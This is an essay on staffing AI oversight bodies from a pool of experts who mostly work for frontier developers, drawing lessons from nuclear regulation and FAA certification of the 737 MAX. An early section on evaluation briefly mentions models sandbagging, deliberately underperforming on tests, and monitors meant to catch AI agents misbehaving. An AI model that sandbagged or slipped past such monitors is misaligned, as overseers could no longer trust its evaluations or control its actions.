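# Staffing a new AI oversight body when most of the experts work for the developers

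## Why a new overseer has to start with insiders

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An oversight body is any public or private organisation whose job is to check what these companies do and report on it. Some are government institutes that test models before release, some are regulators with legal powers, and others are private evaluators who work by agreement with the developers. Most are young, and legislators keep increasing demand for their work. Illinois, for example, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

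All these bodies need people who understand frontier models. The qualified pool is everyone who can do the work competently, before conflict-of-interest rules exclude anyone. An insider is someone who works or recently worked for a company under oversight, or has a financial stake in one. The staffing problem arises because these two groups overlap heavily.

### What the work demands

An overseer has to test models, and test results are easy to misread. If a model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have prompted it badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists other reasons a result can mislead. The model may have seen the test questions during training. It may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to avoid triggering a safety threshold. Or the tested version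 may differ from the one the company releases.

An overseer also has to read safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company argues that its monitoring software would catch its own AI agents misbehaving. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a reader would need to establish whether the monitor covers all the agent activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether anybody reviews the flags.

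Noticing what a company has left out is harder still. Brundage and colleagues point out that an act as small as switching off a safety feature, or carrying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Experience would not solve this by itself, but someone who has never seen the records of a training run would struggle to notice that one is missing.

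### Where people learn it

People learn these skills mostly by doing the work, which few places outside the companies let them do. Universities lack the computing power needed for research on large models, so academics often depend on collaborations with industry, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study based on interviews with AI policy experts. Developers also use their most capable models in their own research, while outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats.

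Technical skill is of limited use without access. The UK's AI Security Institute has strong technical staff, but it could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so outsiders had to rely on the company's word, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Intellectual property law shields much of the remaining knowledge. Regulators also struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more, von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila.

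Von Knebel places the relevant expertise "almost entirely" within the companies under regulation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says most frontier safety expertise is there, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with company staff and the evaluators those companies contract. These are judgements by people close to the field, and a head count might show less concentration. Brundage and colleagues think that many academics already have much of the technical skill an audit needs. An oversight body also needs interviewers, risk analysts and specialists in the settings where people use AI, and it can recruit them elsewhere. "Almost entirely" is probably too strong for technical skill in general, but it seems about right for knowledge of how a developer trains, monitors and secures its unreleased models, and an overseer cannot do without some of that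 knowledge.

### Capture

The standard objection to staffing an overseer with insiders is capture, in which oversight comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Most discussions of capture start from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He wrote that industries want four main things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

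In one test, Stigler used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so the railways had most reason to press for tight limits where rail hauls were short. Farmers wanted heavy trucks. The limits were in fact looser where rail hauls were long and where farms had many trucks. These two factors and road quality together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

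Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, observe that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online economics publication, counts the article's most famous line as an overclaim. More important for staffing, Stigler's mechanism works through politics, and would work just as well if nobody at the regulator had ever met anyone from the regulated industry.

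Later writers have tightened the definition. Wei and colleagues call a regulator captured only if industry influence led it to a policy outcome against the public interest. That excludes a regulator that takes sound advice from a company, and one that makes mistakes on its own. Von Knebel also distinguishes degrees of capture, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, while weak capture only reduces the benefits of regulation. A new overseer that is somewhat compromised may therefore still be better than none.

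The route that depends most directly on staffing is the revolving door, the movement of staff in either direction between an overseer and the companies it oversees. The usual fear is that an official will go easy on a company that might later offer them a job. But before 2008, American financial regulators repeatedly sided with the banks, often on arguments that were plausible at the time, and self-interest alone did not seem to explain it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, James Kwak (2014) describes a less tangible influence he calls cultural capture, which works through shared outlook, status and friendships, without any payment or promise. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as their own kind, look up to, or know socially.

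The evidence for this comes largely from experiments outside banking. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, players whom the researchers labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although these labels were also in effect random. Kwak gives an anecdote from banking. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. One of its executives introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

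Kwak concedes that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because a regulator's beliefs always have several possible causes. A regulator's sense of identity also doesn't have to favour industry. People who apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment, and they stay committed to it because they see it as their job. A good deal may therefore depend on whom a new body attracts and what they think their job is.

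Something similar may already be happening in AI. Kalkar and colleagues quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and the staff of frontier developers, and warn of a "monoculture" in how both think about risk. That would apply even to evaluators who have never been employed by a developer.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues asked whether industry was capturing American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States, the European Union and Britain. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert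 a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | What industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frames the problems and priorities to suit itself | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies and takes part in policy-making directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information or shares it selectively | 9 |
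| Status | Benefits from deference to technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Floods officials with submissions | 1 |

The counts show what experts worried about, not how effective each channel is. The sample was small and not random, and nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, which was central to Stigler's theory, and one of them dismissed the idea, arguing that a billion-dollar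 training run is already enough of a barrier to entry.

The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as rules took effect. Wei and colleagues report that an executive at an American advocacy group compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible leaders both lacked ties to industry and would not look for a job there after leaving government. No interviewee thought that regulators identified with the AI industry as the regulators Kwak described had identified with the banks, but there were hardly any AI regulators in early 2024. Many considered targeted remedies for cultural capture largely unworkable.

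### Three risks that pull against each other

The usual safeguards deal with money and employment. Recusal means standing aside from decisions about a company one has ties to. Kalkar and colleagues would require it of any evaluator who holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. A cooling-off period bars people who leave one side from working for the other, or on matters involving it, for a set time. Divestment means selling shares or other stakes in the companies under oversight, which former employees of a privately held developer may find hard to do at short notice.

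Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the qualified pool. Many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Cooling-off periods can also deter recruits who worry about limiting their later careers. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company being audited, that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs, and that a recent employee be allowed to join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. They recognize that the lead might then be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work. They respond that this could happen under any rule, and that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would help.

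Loose conflict-of-interest rules make capture more likely, and even good ones prevent only part of it. A former employee who has sold every share and waited out a cooling-off period still has the same friends and much the same view of what counts as a serious risk.

An oversight body that excludes insiders altogether loses competence, and with it a good deal of independence. Regulators who fall behind the technology cannot ask critical questions, as von Knebel argues, and if they cannot check a company's claims, they come to depend on whatever data the company chooses to supply. The industry then still influences the body through that data. This seems to be the strongest reason for letting some insiders in at the start, because an overseer needs at least a few people who can tell when the company's account is wrong.

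### Five ways to start

A new body can hire insiders outright, as the first nuclear regulators did. This is probably the quickest way to get the skill, but insiders bring the developers' outlook with them and often own stock in the companies they would oversee.

A new overseer can delegate, letting a developer's own employees carry out checks on the overseer's behalf. This arrangement has a long history in American aircraft certification. It reduces the number of experts the overseer needs, but the employees doing the checking still answer to the developer.

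A new overseer can borrow experts through secondment, a temporary loan of staff from one organisation to another. The British civil service runs formal secondment schemes, and Canada's government aims to bring in 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields. Von Knebel warns that secondees take their knowledge with them when they leave. Unless the host organisation learns from them, it may end up more dependent on outside experts than before.

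The overseer can place outsiders inside the companies as embedded evaluators, who assess a developer with access close to an employee's. In 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting them. Embedded evaluators have current knowledge of unreleased systems, which a former employee soon loses, but they also work alongside the people they are assessing. Kwak's "one of you" anecdote comes from much the same setting, since the main regulator of a large American bank typically keeps a team on site.

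A new overseer can instead train new people. Brundage and colleagues would begin with graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who have many of the skills and could use the extra income. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those used in forensic laboratories, with some hidden in routine work so that evaluators can't tell them from real cases. As of November 2026, there were no criteria for certifying AI evaluators and no institutions to certify them. Training is also likely to be the slowest way to begin, and the first teachers would have to come largely from the existing pool of experts.

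## Nuclear power: regulators recruited from the builders

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the government or its contractors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had taken over the wartime bomb programme in 1947, owned every reactor it had to keep safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it both to help a private industry grow and to license that industry's plants and protect the public from them.

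Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, considered giving regulation to a separate agency but decided against it, largely because of staffing. The two agencies would have had to recruit from the same few specialists, and each might have left the other short. A conflict of interest seemed a minor problem by comparison. Many officials worried more about too much regulation than too little. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission who had worked on the bomb, feared in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

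### The first hires

The AEC put one of its own lawyers, Harold Price, in charge of regulation. He had no scientific training, and at first he expected to need only a small technical staff to understand what applicants and the AEC's other divisions were telling him. By the end of 1955 his division had 143 people, 58 of them at Oak Ridge in Tennessee handling radioactive isotopes. The group that judged reactor hazards had one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries when it joined the division, and grew to fourteen professionals within a year.

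The senior recruits all came from the bomb programme, the universities or industry, and some had worked in more than one. Frank Pittman moved from the AEC's production division and had earlier made plutonium at Los Alamos. Clifford Beck had worked on the Manhattan Project before he started the first university research reactor, at North Carolina State College. He came on leave and stayed permanently. C. Rogers McCullough came on leave from the chemical company Monsanto and ran hazard evaluation for about a year. Throughout that time he also chaired the outside committee that reviewed his staff's work, which troubled some of the committee's members.

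### The committee that could object

That committee was older than the regulatory staff. According to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, the AEC set up the committee in 1947 to judge reactors proposed by its own laboratories and contractors. Its first chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, later recalled that it had been about as popular as a traffic cop, and as necessary. Friends who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

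Teller's committee had almost no accident record to learn from, so it required designers to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, and he resigned after one meeting. The method suited a body with few people and little data, but it worked only if the members knew reactors well enough to think of something the designers had missed.

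In 1953 the AEC merged this group with another that dealt with reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman quoted by the American Nuclear Society, credits Teller's group with a lasting habit of candour "even at the risk of taking unpopular positions".

The habit faced a hard test in 1956. A group of companies led by the head of Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, about 30 miles from Detroit. In a June letter, the committee wrote that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Later that month the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read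 the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. AEC officials had regarded the letter as an internal matter, and Price opposed giving it to the Joint Committee. The AEC granted the permit in August.

Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee a statutory body that had to review every plant application, and by requiring the AEC to publish the committee's recommendations. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, had warned that new reactors always bring surprises, some in details that look trivial. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant in the Detroit reactor, and some of its fuel melted.

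The members were largely insiders. The ten names on the NRC's *ACRS Committee Membership List* for 1957 include McCullough, Brooks, Manson Benedict of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Donald Rogers, who worked for a chemical company. By 1964, according to *Containing the Atom*, the NRC's official history of 1960s regulation, the AEC barred current employees of the nuclear industry but allowed retired ones. Most of the fifteen members held full-time posts at universities, national laboratories or other research institutions. They favoured nuclear power as much as AEC officials did, but had a much smaller institutional stake in its rapid growth. They elected their own chairman and set their own agenda. They met for three days a month and most had another employer, which probably made it easier to object.

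### A small staff in a large agency

The regulatory staff had less freedom. It grew from 339 people in 1964 to 540 in 1971, in an agency of about 7,000, while utilities ordered many new and much larger plants. Other AEC offices regarded regulation as a backwater. They agreed that reactor safety was vital, but they also saw advantages in a regulatory staff that was isolated, small and overworked. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC through the 1960s, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation.

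The AEC tried to separate the two jobs without splitting the agency. From 1961 Price reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programmes. In 1963 his staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters, though mainly because headquarters had run out of room. Boards with a majority of outside technical experts began to hold the public hearings on construction permits, and the AEC restricted private conversations between its staff and the people deciding a case. These boards rarely heard a real dispute, because the staff and the applicant settled their differences beforehand and then both appeared in support of the application.

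Officials moved between government bodies as well as between government and industry. Peter Morris, who ran reactor licensing from 1966, had worked in the nuclear industry and at the AEC, and believed this helped him understand both the industry's needs and the safety issues. James Ramey had been staff director of the Joint Committee before he joined the Commission in 1962. According to Power Magazine, moves between the two were common in both directions, so the AEC's congressional overseers often knew its officials as former colleagues.

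In 1965 the AEC appointed a seven-member panel to review its licensing procedures. The chairman was a lawyer who had been the AEC's general counsel, and Benedict was a member. The others were senior employees of companies that built or ran reactors, or consultants to them. The panel praised the regulatory staff and urged the AEC to cut the time for a construction permit from at least a year to about six months. It also wanted the safeguards committee to review only the applications the committee considered important, instead of all of them. The AEC adopted many of the panel's ideas but kept some of the checks the panel wanted to loosen.

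The committee's role is still disputed. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends that the committee concentrate on novel and high-risk questions and leave routine ones alone. Half a century after the NRC opened, the report also recommends more staff in the agency's key offices and a stronger supply of recruits.

Seaborg and Price remarked in 1970 that the AEC had been predicting a separate regulator "in five or ten years" since 1955. At first, a major reason for waiting was the shortage of specialists. In 1967 AEC and industry officials argued that experience with nuclear power was still too limited to separate regulation from research and development. A year later the AEC's general counsel accepted that a new agency would judge reactor safety more impartially, but he thought the drawbacks were greater. A separate agency could burden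 the AEC's development programmes, duplicate administrative work and hinder informal consultation.

### The cooling hearings

The arrangement broke down over a technical question on which the AEC's own experts disagreed. If a large pipe bursts in a reactor, the cooling water escapes, and the core can melt even after the reactor has shut down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. An emergency system is supposed to pump in fresh water. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that a melted core might break through the containment building of a large plant. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

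The AEC was planning a reactor to test emergency cooling, but the project kept slipping. According to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation, the AEC took money from it and from other safety research to pay for work on breeder reactors, over the complaints of the regulatory staff and the safeguards committee. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core. When they let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water, steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail, but they did show that engineers' methods for predicting such accidents could be badly wrong.

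The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Two specialists on the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had already warned in writing that nobody understood the systems' performance well enough to base licensing decisions on it. Scientists at the AEC's national laboratories had doubts too. When news of the tests got out, the AEC agreed to a public hearing, which began in January 1972.

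The board that ran the hearing consisted of AEC employees, as Ford and Kendall (1974) point out. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall took part as members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which gave technical support to sixty citizens' groups. They opposed the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities. The safeguards committee stayed away. Its chairman, Siess (1972), told the AEC in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the committee should give the public its advice only in written reports agreed by its members, and that neither the members nor their staff should take part in person.

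The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. The testimony mattered more, because it showed the public how divided the AEC's experts were. Some of the best-informed critics of emergency cooling worked for the AEC or its laboratories and had spent their careers in nuclear energy, so insiders do not always go easy on their industry. The agency had the knowledge it needed, but its leaders had strong reasons to play down what their experts told them.

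### The split of 1974

Congress broke up the AEC during the energy crisis that followed the Arab oil embargo. President Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One took over research and development. The other, the NRC, took over the AEC's regulatory work and most of the staff who did it. The safeguards committee moved to the NRC intact, and a sitting AEC commissioner, the former astronaut William Anders, became the first chairman.

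The people were largely the same after the split, but the final decisions were no longer made by those responsible for developing reactors. AEC commissioners ran the development programmes and could overrule the regulatory staff, whereas nobody at the NRC had a reactor programme to protect. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office with a substantial budget (NRC, 2014), and its safety research money no longer went to the breeder reactor.

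An early NRC decision suggests that this made a difference. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a large study of the chances of a severe accident, which concluded that nuclear power was very safe compared with fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics inside and outside the NRC said the data did not support the study's confident summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that summary. The AEC seems unlikely to have done so while it was promoting the technology.

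Officials also brought old habits of thought from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the AEC, suggested that the agency stop approving a kind of containment that relies on water or ice to condense escaping steam. Joseph Hendrie, a senior official in reactor licensing, found the idea attractive but replied that overturning such a well-established policy could be the end of nuclear power. Hendrie was chairman of the NRC on 28 March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and about half of a reactor core melted.

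President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. The commission also called for changes in people's attitudes, which it thought mattered more than technical fixes. Congress's auditors at the GAO also criticised the agency in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980). They found improvements since 1975, but called its performance slow, indecisive and "complacent". They blamed this largely on weak leadership by the commissioners, who had failed to set goals or define their own roles.

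The split seems to have dealt with the conflict of interest fairly well but did almost nothing about complacency. That fits the distinction between ordinary and cultural capture. A new law can remove an official's reason to favour a technology, but not the assumptions the official formed while helping to build it.

### Britain after Windscale

Britain separated its regulator from its builders fifteen years earlier, but only in part. In October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, in a reactor that made plutonium for bombs. Radioactive iodine spread over the surrounding farms, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. The reactor's operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was a state body that designed reactors, ran them and judged their safety.

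The government asked Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, to examine how the Authority worked. His committees found that it was short of experienced and qualified people. It had expanded quickly to serve both the weapons programme and the new civil power stations, and its senior staff were overburdened. The Authority then set up a central health and safety branch. This strengthened its internal checks, but it also increased the Authority's need for the specialists that any outside regulator would need.

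The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act of 1959 required companies and electricity boards to get a licence from a minister before building or running a reactor. The Ministry of Power created an outside regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, to examine their plans and inspect their sites. The inspectorate had few places to recruit people who already knew reactors other than the Authority, the electricity boards and the firms building the power stations.

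The Authority's own sites did not need a licence under the Act, so the new inspectors had no power over Windscale. They gained it only in 1971, when a new state-owned company, British Nuclear Fuels, took over the site. The Authority's other sites stayed outside the system until 1990. The exemption lasted long after the shortage of inspectors that might have justified it in 1960, when a handful of them could hardly have second-guessed the body that knew most about reactors.

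### Inspectors who work at the plant

American regulators changed how they inspected plants as well as who they answered to. The NRC's inspectors had worked from regional offices and visited plants occasionally. In 1978 the agency began stationing some of them permanently at plants, and after Three Mile Island it extended the practice to every site. Resident inspectors have offices at the plant, can enter the control room at any hour, and read the operators' logs and repair records. They see how the company runs the plant on an ordinary day, which inspectors on announced visits might miss.

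Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors spend years among the people they inspect, as resident examiners do at large banks. The NRC therefore limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. It raised the limit from five years to seven. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and they have to be careful about socialising with plant staff, which can be awkward in a small town where the plant is the main employer.

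The limit forces inspectors to leave a plant after they have learned its particular design and history of repairs, and often to move their families. Raising the limit from five years to seven keeps that knowledge at the plant longer but gives inspectors more time to befriend the staff. The NRC can move people partly because plants are similar enough for much of an inspector's knowledge to carry over. It could also recruit veterans of the navy's nuclear submarines and ships, who had learned to run reactors without working for a power company. The evaluators now placed inside AI companies cannot be recruited from a comparable source.

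### Peer review after Three Mile Island

American utilities responded to the accident by founding their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nine months later, in 1979. INPO sends teams to examine how each plant runs. The teams combine its permanent staff with people on loan from utilities and current employees of other plants, so almost everyone on them is an insider. Many people in the field credit INPO with a large part of the improvement that followed, even though its reliance on insiders makes it look like the weakest arrangement in nuclear safety.

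The best-known explanation is in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. His main argument is that after Three Mile Island, utility executives understood that another serious accident at any American plant could end the industry, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their plants. Most utilities were local monopolies and did not compete for customers, which made it easier to share methods and admit mistakes. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the submarine Nautilus, and he and other former naval officers brought with them the navy's exacting standards for running reactors.

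INPO graded each plant and reported the results to its chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's, and those whose plants ranked near the bottom had to face the others. Rees thinks this worked because the executives wanted the respect of the people judging them. INPO promoted safety through the same desire for industry leaders' approval that, in Kwak's account, leads some regulators to lean towards industry.

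Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment for the company's board, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the NRC's backing, because a company can't ignore an order to close the way it can ignore its peers. The industry's mutual insurer also helps by taking INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

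The strongest criticism of INPO is that it works in secret. It gives its evaluations to the plants and lets the NRC see them, but does not publish them. Its defenders say that operators would admit far less if their admissions might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Critics answer that people living near a plant cannot find out how the industry's own experts rate it, and that nobody outside can check whether INPO is too lenient. A consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for reports that INPO had given the NRC. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally make public.

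Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much INPO contributed to the sharp drop in emergency shutdowns at American plants after 1980, because the NRC tightened its rules and put inspectors at every site in the same years. In any case, INPO's conditions would be hard to reproduce among frontier developers, which compete directly for customers and staff and have much more to lose than nuclear plant operators do by showing a rival's employees how they work.

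## Aircraft certification: company engineers acting for the regulator

INPO's reviewers come mostly from other power companies, but in American aviation a manufacturer's own engineers approve much of its work on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The law lets the agency delegate parts of that job to qualified people outside it, and the FAA has done so for more than half a century.

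The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of how this arrangement works and how it failed with the 737 MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Most of its facts come from Boeing and FAA records or from other investigations, so they are probably more reliable than its harsher judgements.

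### How delegation works

The FAA delegates because it has too few specialists to check every part of an airliner and because a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than an outsider can. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate for the same reasons.

The manufacturer first divides the work into certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans and documents to judge itself and which to delegate. The manufacturer then does its tests and analyses. On a delegated item, one of the company's engineers, acting for the FAA, decides whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA should review the delegated work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery.

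The FAA intended to keep anything new or critical to safety for its own staff and to delegate only familiar, low-risk items. But company engineers acting for the FAA do most of the certification work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

### From individuals to a company-wide authorisation

Under the older system, the FAA picked individual engineers, some of them company employees and some independent consultants. In 2005 it introduced the Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, which sets up a unit of its own employees to do the FAA's work. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 engineers.

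| | Individual designee | Company-wide authorisation, before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer | The FAA | The company, with little FAA involvement |
| Who pays | The employer, or clients if the engineer is a consultant | The company |
| Who supervises the delegated work | A named contact at the FAA | Company managers, with an FAA office overseeing the whole unit |
| How the engineer reaches the FAA | Directly and regularly | Mostly through company managers and advisers |

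The change was partly a response to the staffing problem, since FAA experts had been fielding many questions from Boeing's engineers. Routing the questions through managers saved the experts time, but they also heard less from the engineers. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. That threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, because the FAA rarely removed designees. In one case, the FAA took more than three years to drop a designee whose work had worried it since 1997.

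Even with so much of the work delegated, the FAA struggled to find enough experts. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, or roughly one FAA engineer for every 60 company engineers acting on its behalf. Each Boeing airliner programme had two FAA technical staff, some of whom were new and had little certification experience. In 2015 the transportation department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the FAA had no sound way to work out how many people it needed to oversee company units doing delegated work, and that its inspectors often caught paperwork errors instead of serious risks. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that it "contradicts human nature" to trust a company under financial pressure always to reach the right finding.

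### What the FAA knew about the MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some critical situations. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

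The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but hardly anyone there understood how it had changed. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabiliser. A delegated engineer agreed. The House committee concedes that this description was technically accurate and that some of the documents Boeing gave the FAA called MCAS new.

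MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a version that also worked at lower speeds and could move it by 2.5 degrees. The same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew either.

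FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes because they took part in tests of the new version, but they did not tell the agency's other offices. The engineers responsible for certifying the plane were never informed, Courthouse News reported, citing the inspector general's 2020 timeline of the certification. Boeing had not submitted certification documents covering the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range. Both accounts could be true, because information given to one part of a regulator may not reach the right specialist.

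### What the FAA had delegated

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had at first rightly kept the two main safety analyses covering MCAS for its own staff, but it delegated their approval near the end, when it had little time left to check them. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other that needed corrections, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version.

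The FAA concentrated on the parts it thought riskiest, such as the larger engines and landing gear changes, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The certification process produced 88 issue papers on particular features of the plane, but none was specifically about MCAS. An international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes thought FAA staff would probably have asked for such a paper if they had understood the software, and that it would probably have exposed the danger.

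Several of Boeing's delegated engineers had seen parts of the problem. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In 2016 another asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed that concern, made small adjustments and found no real breach of a requirement. Several of the engineers also knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by itself, and that the pilot had judged the result "catastrophic". None of this reached the FAA, because no rule required the engineers to pass it on.

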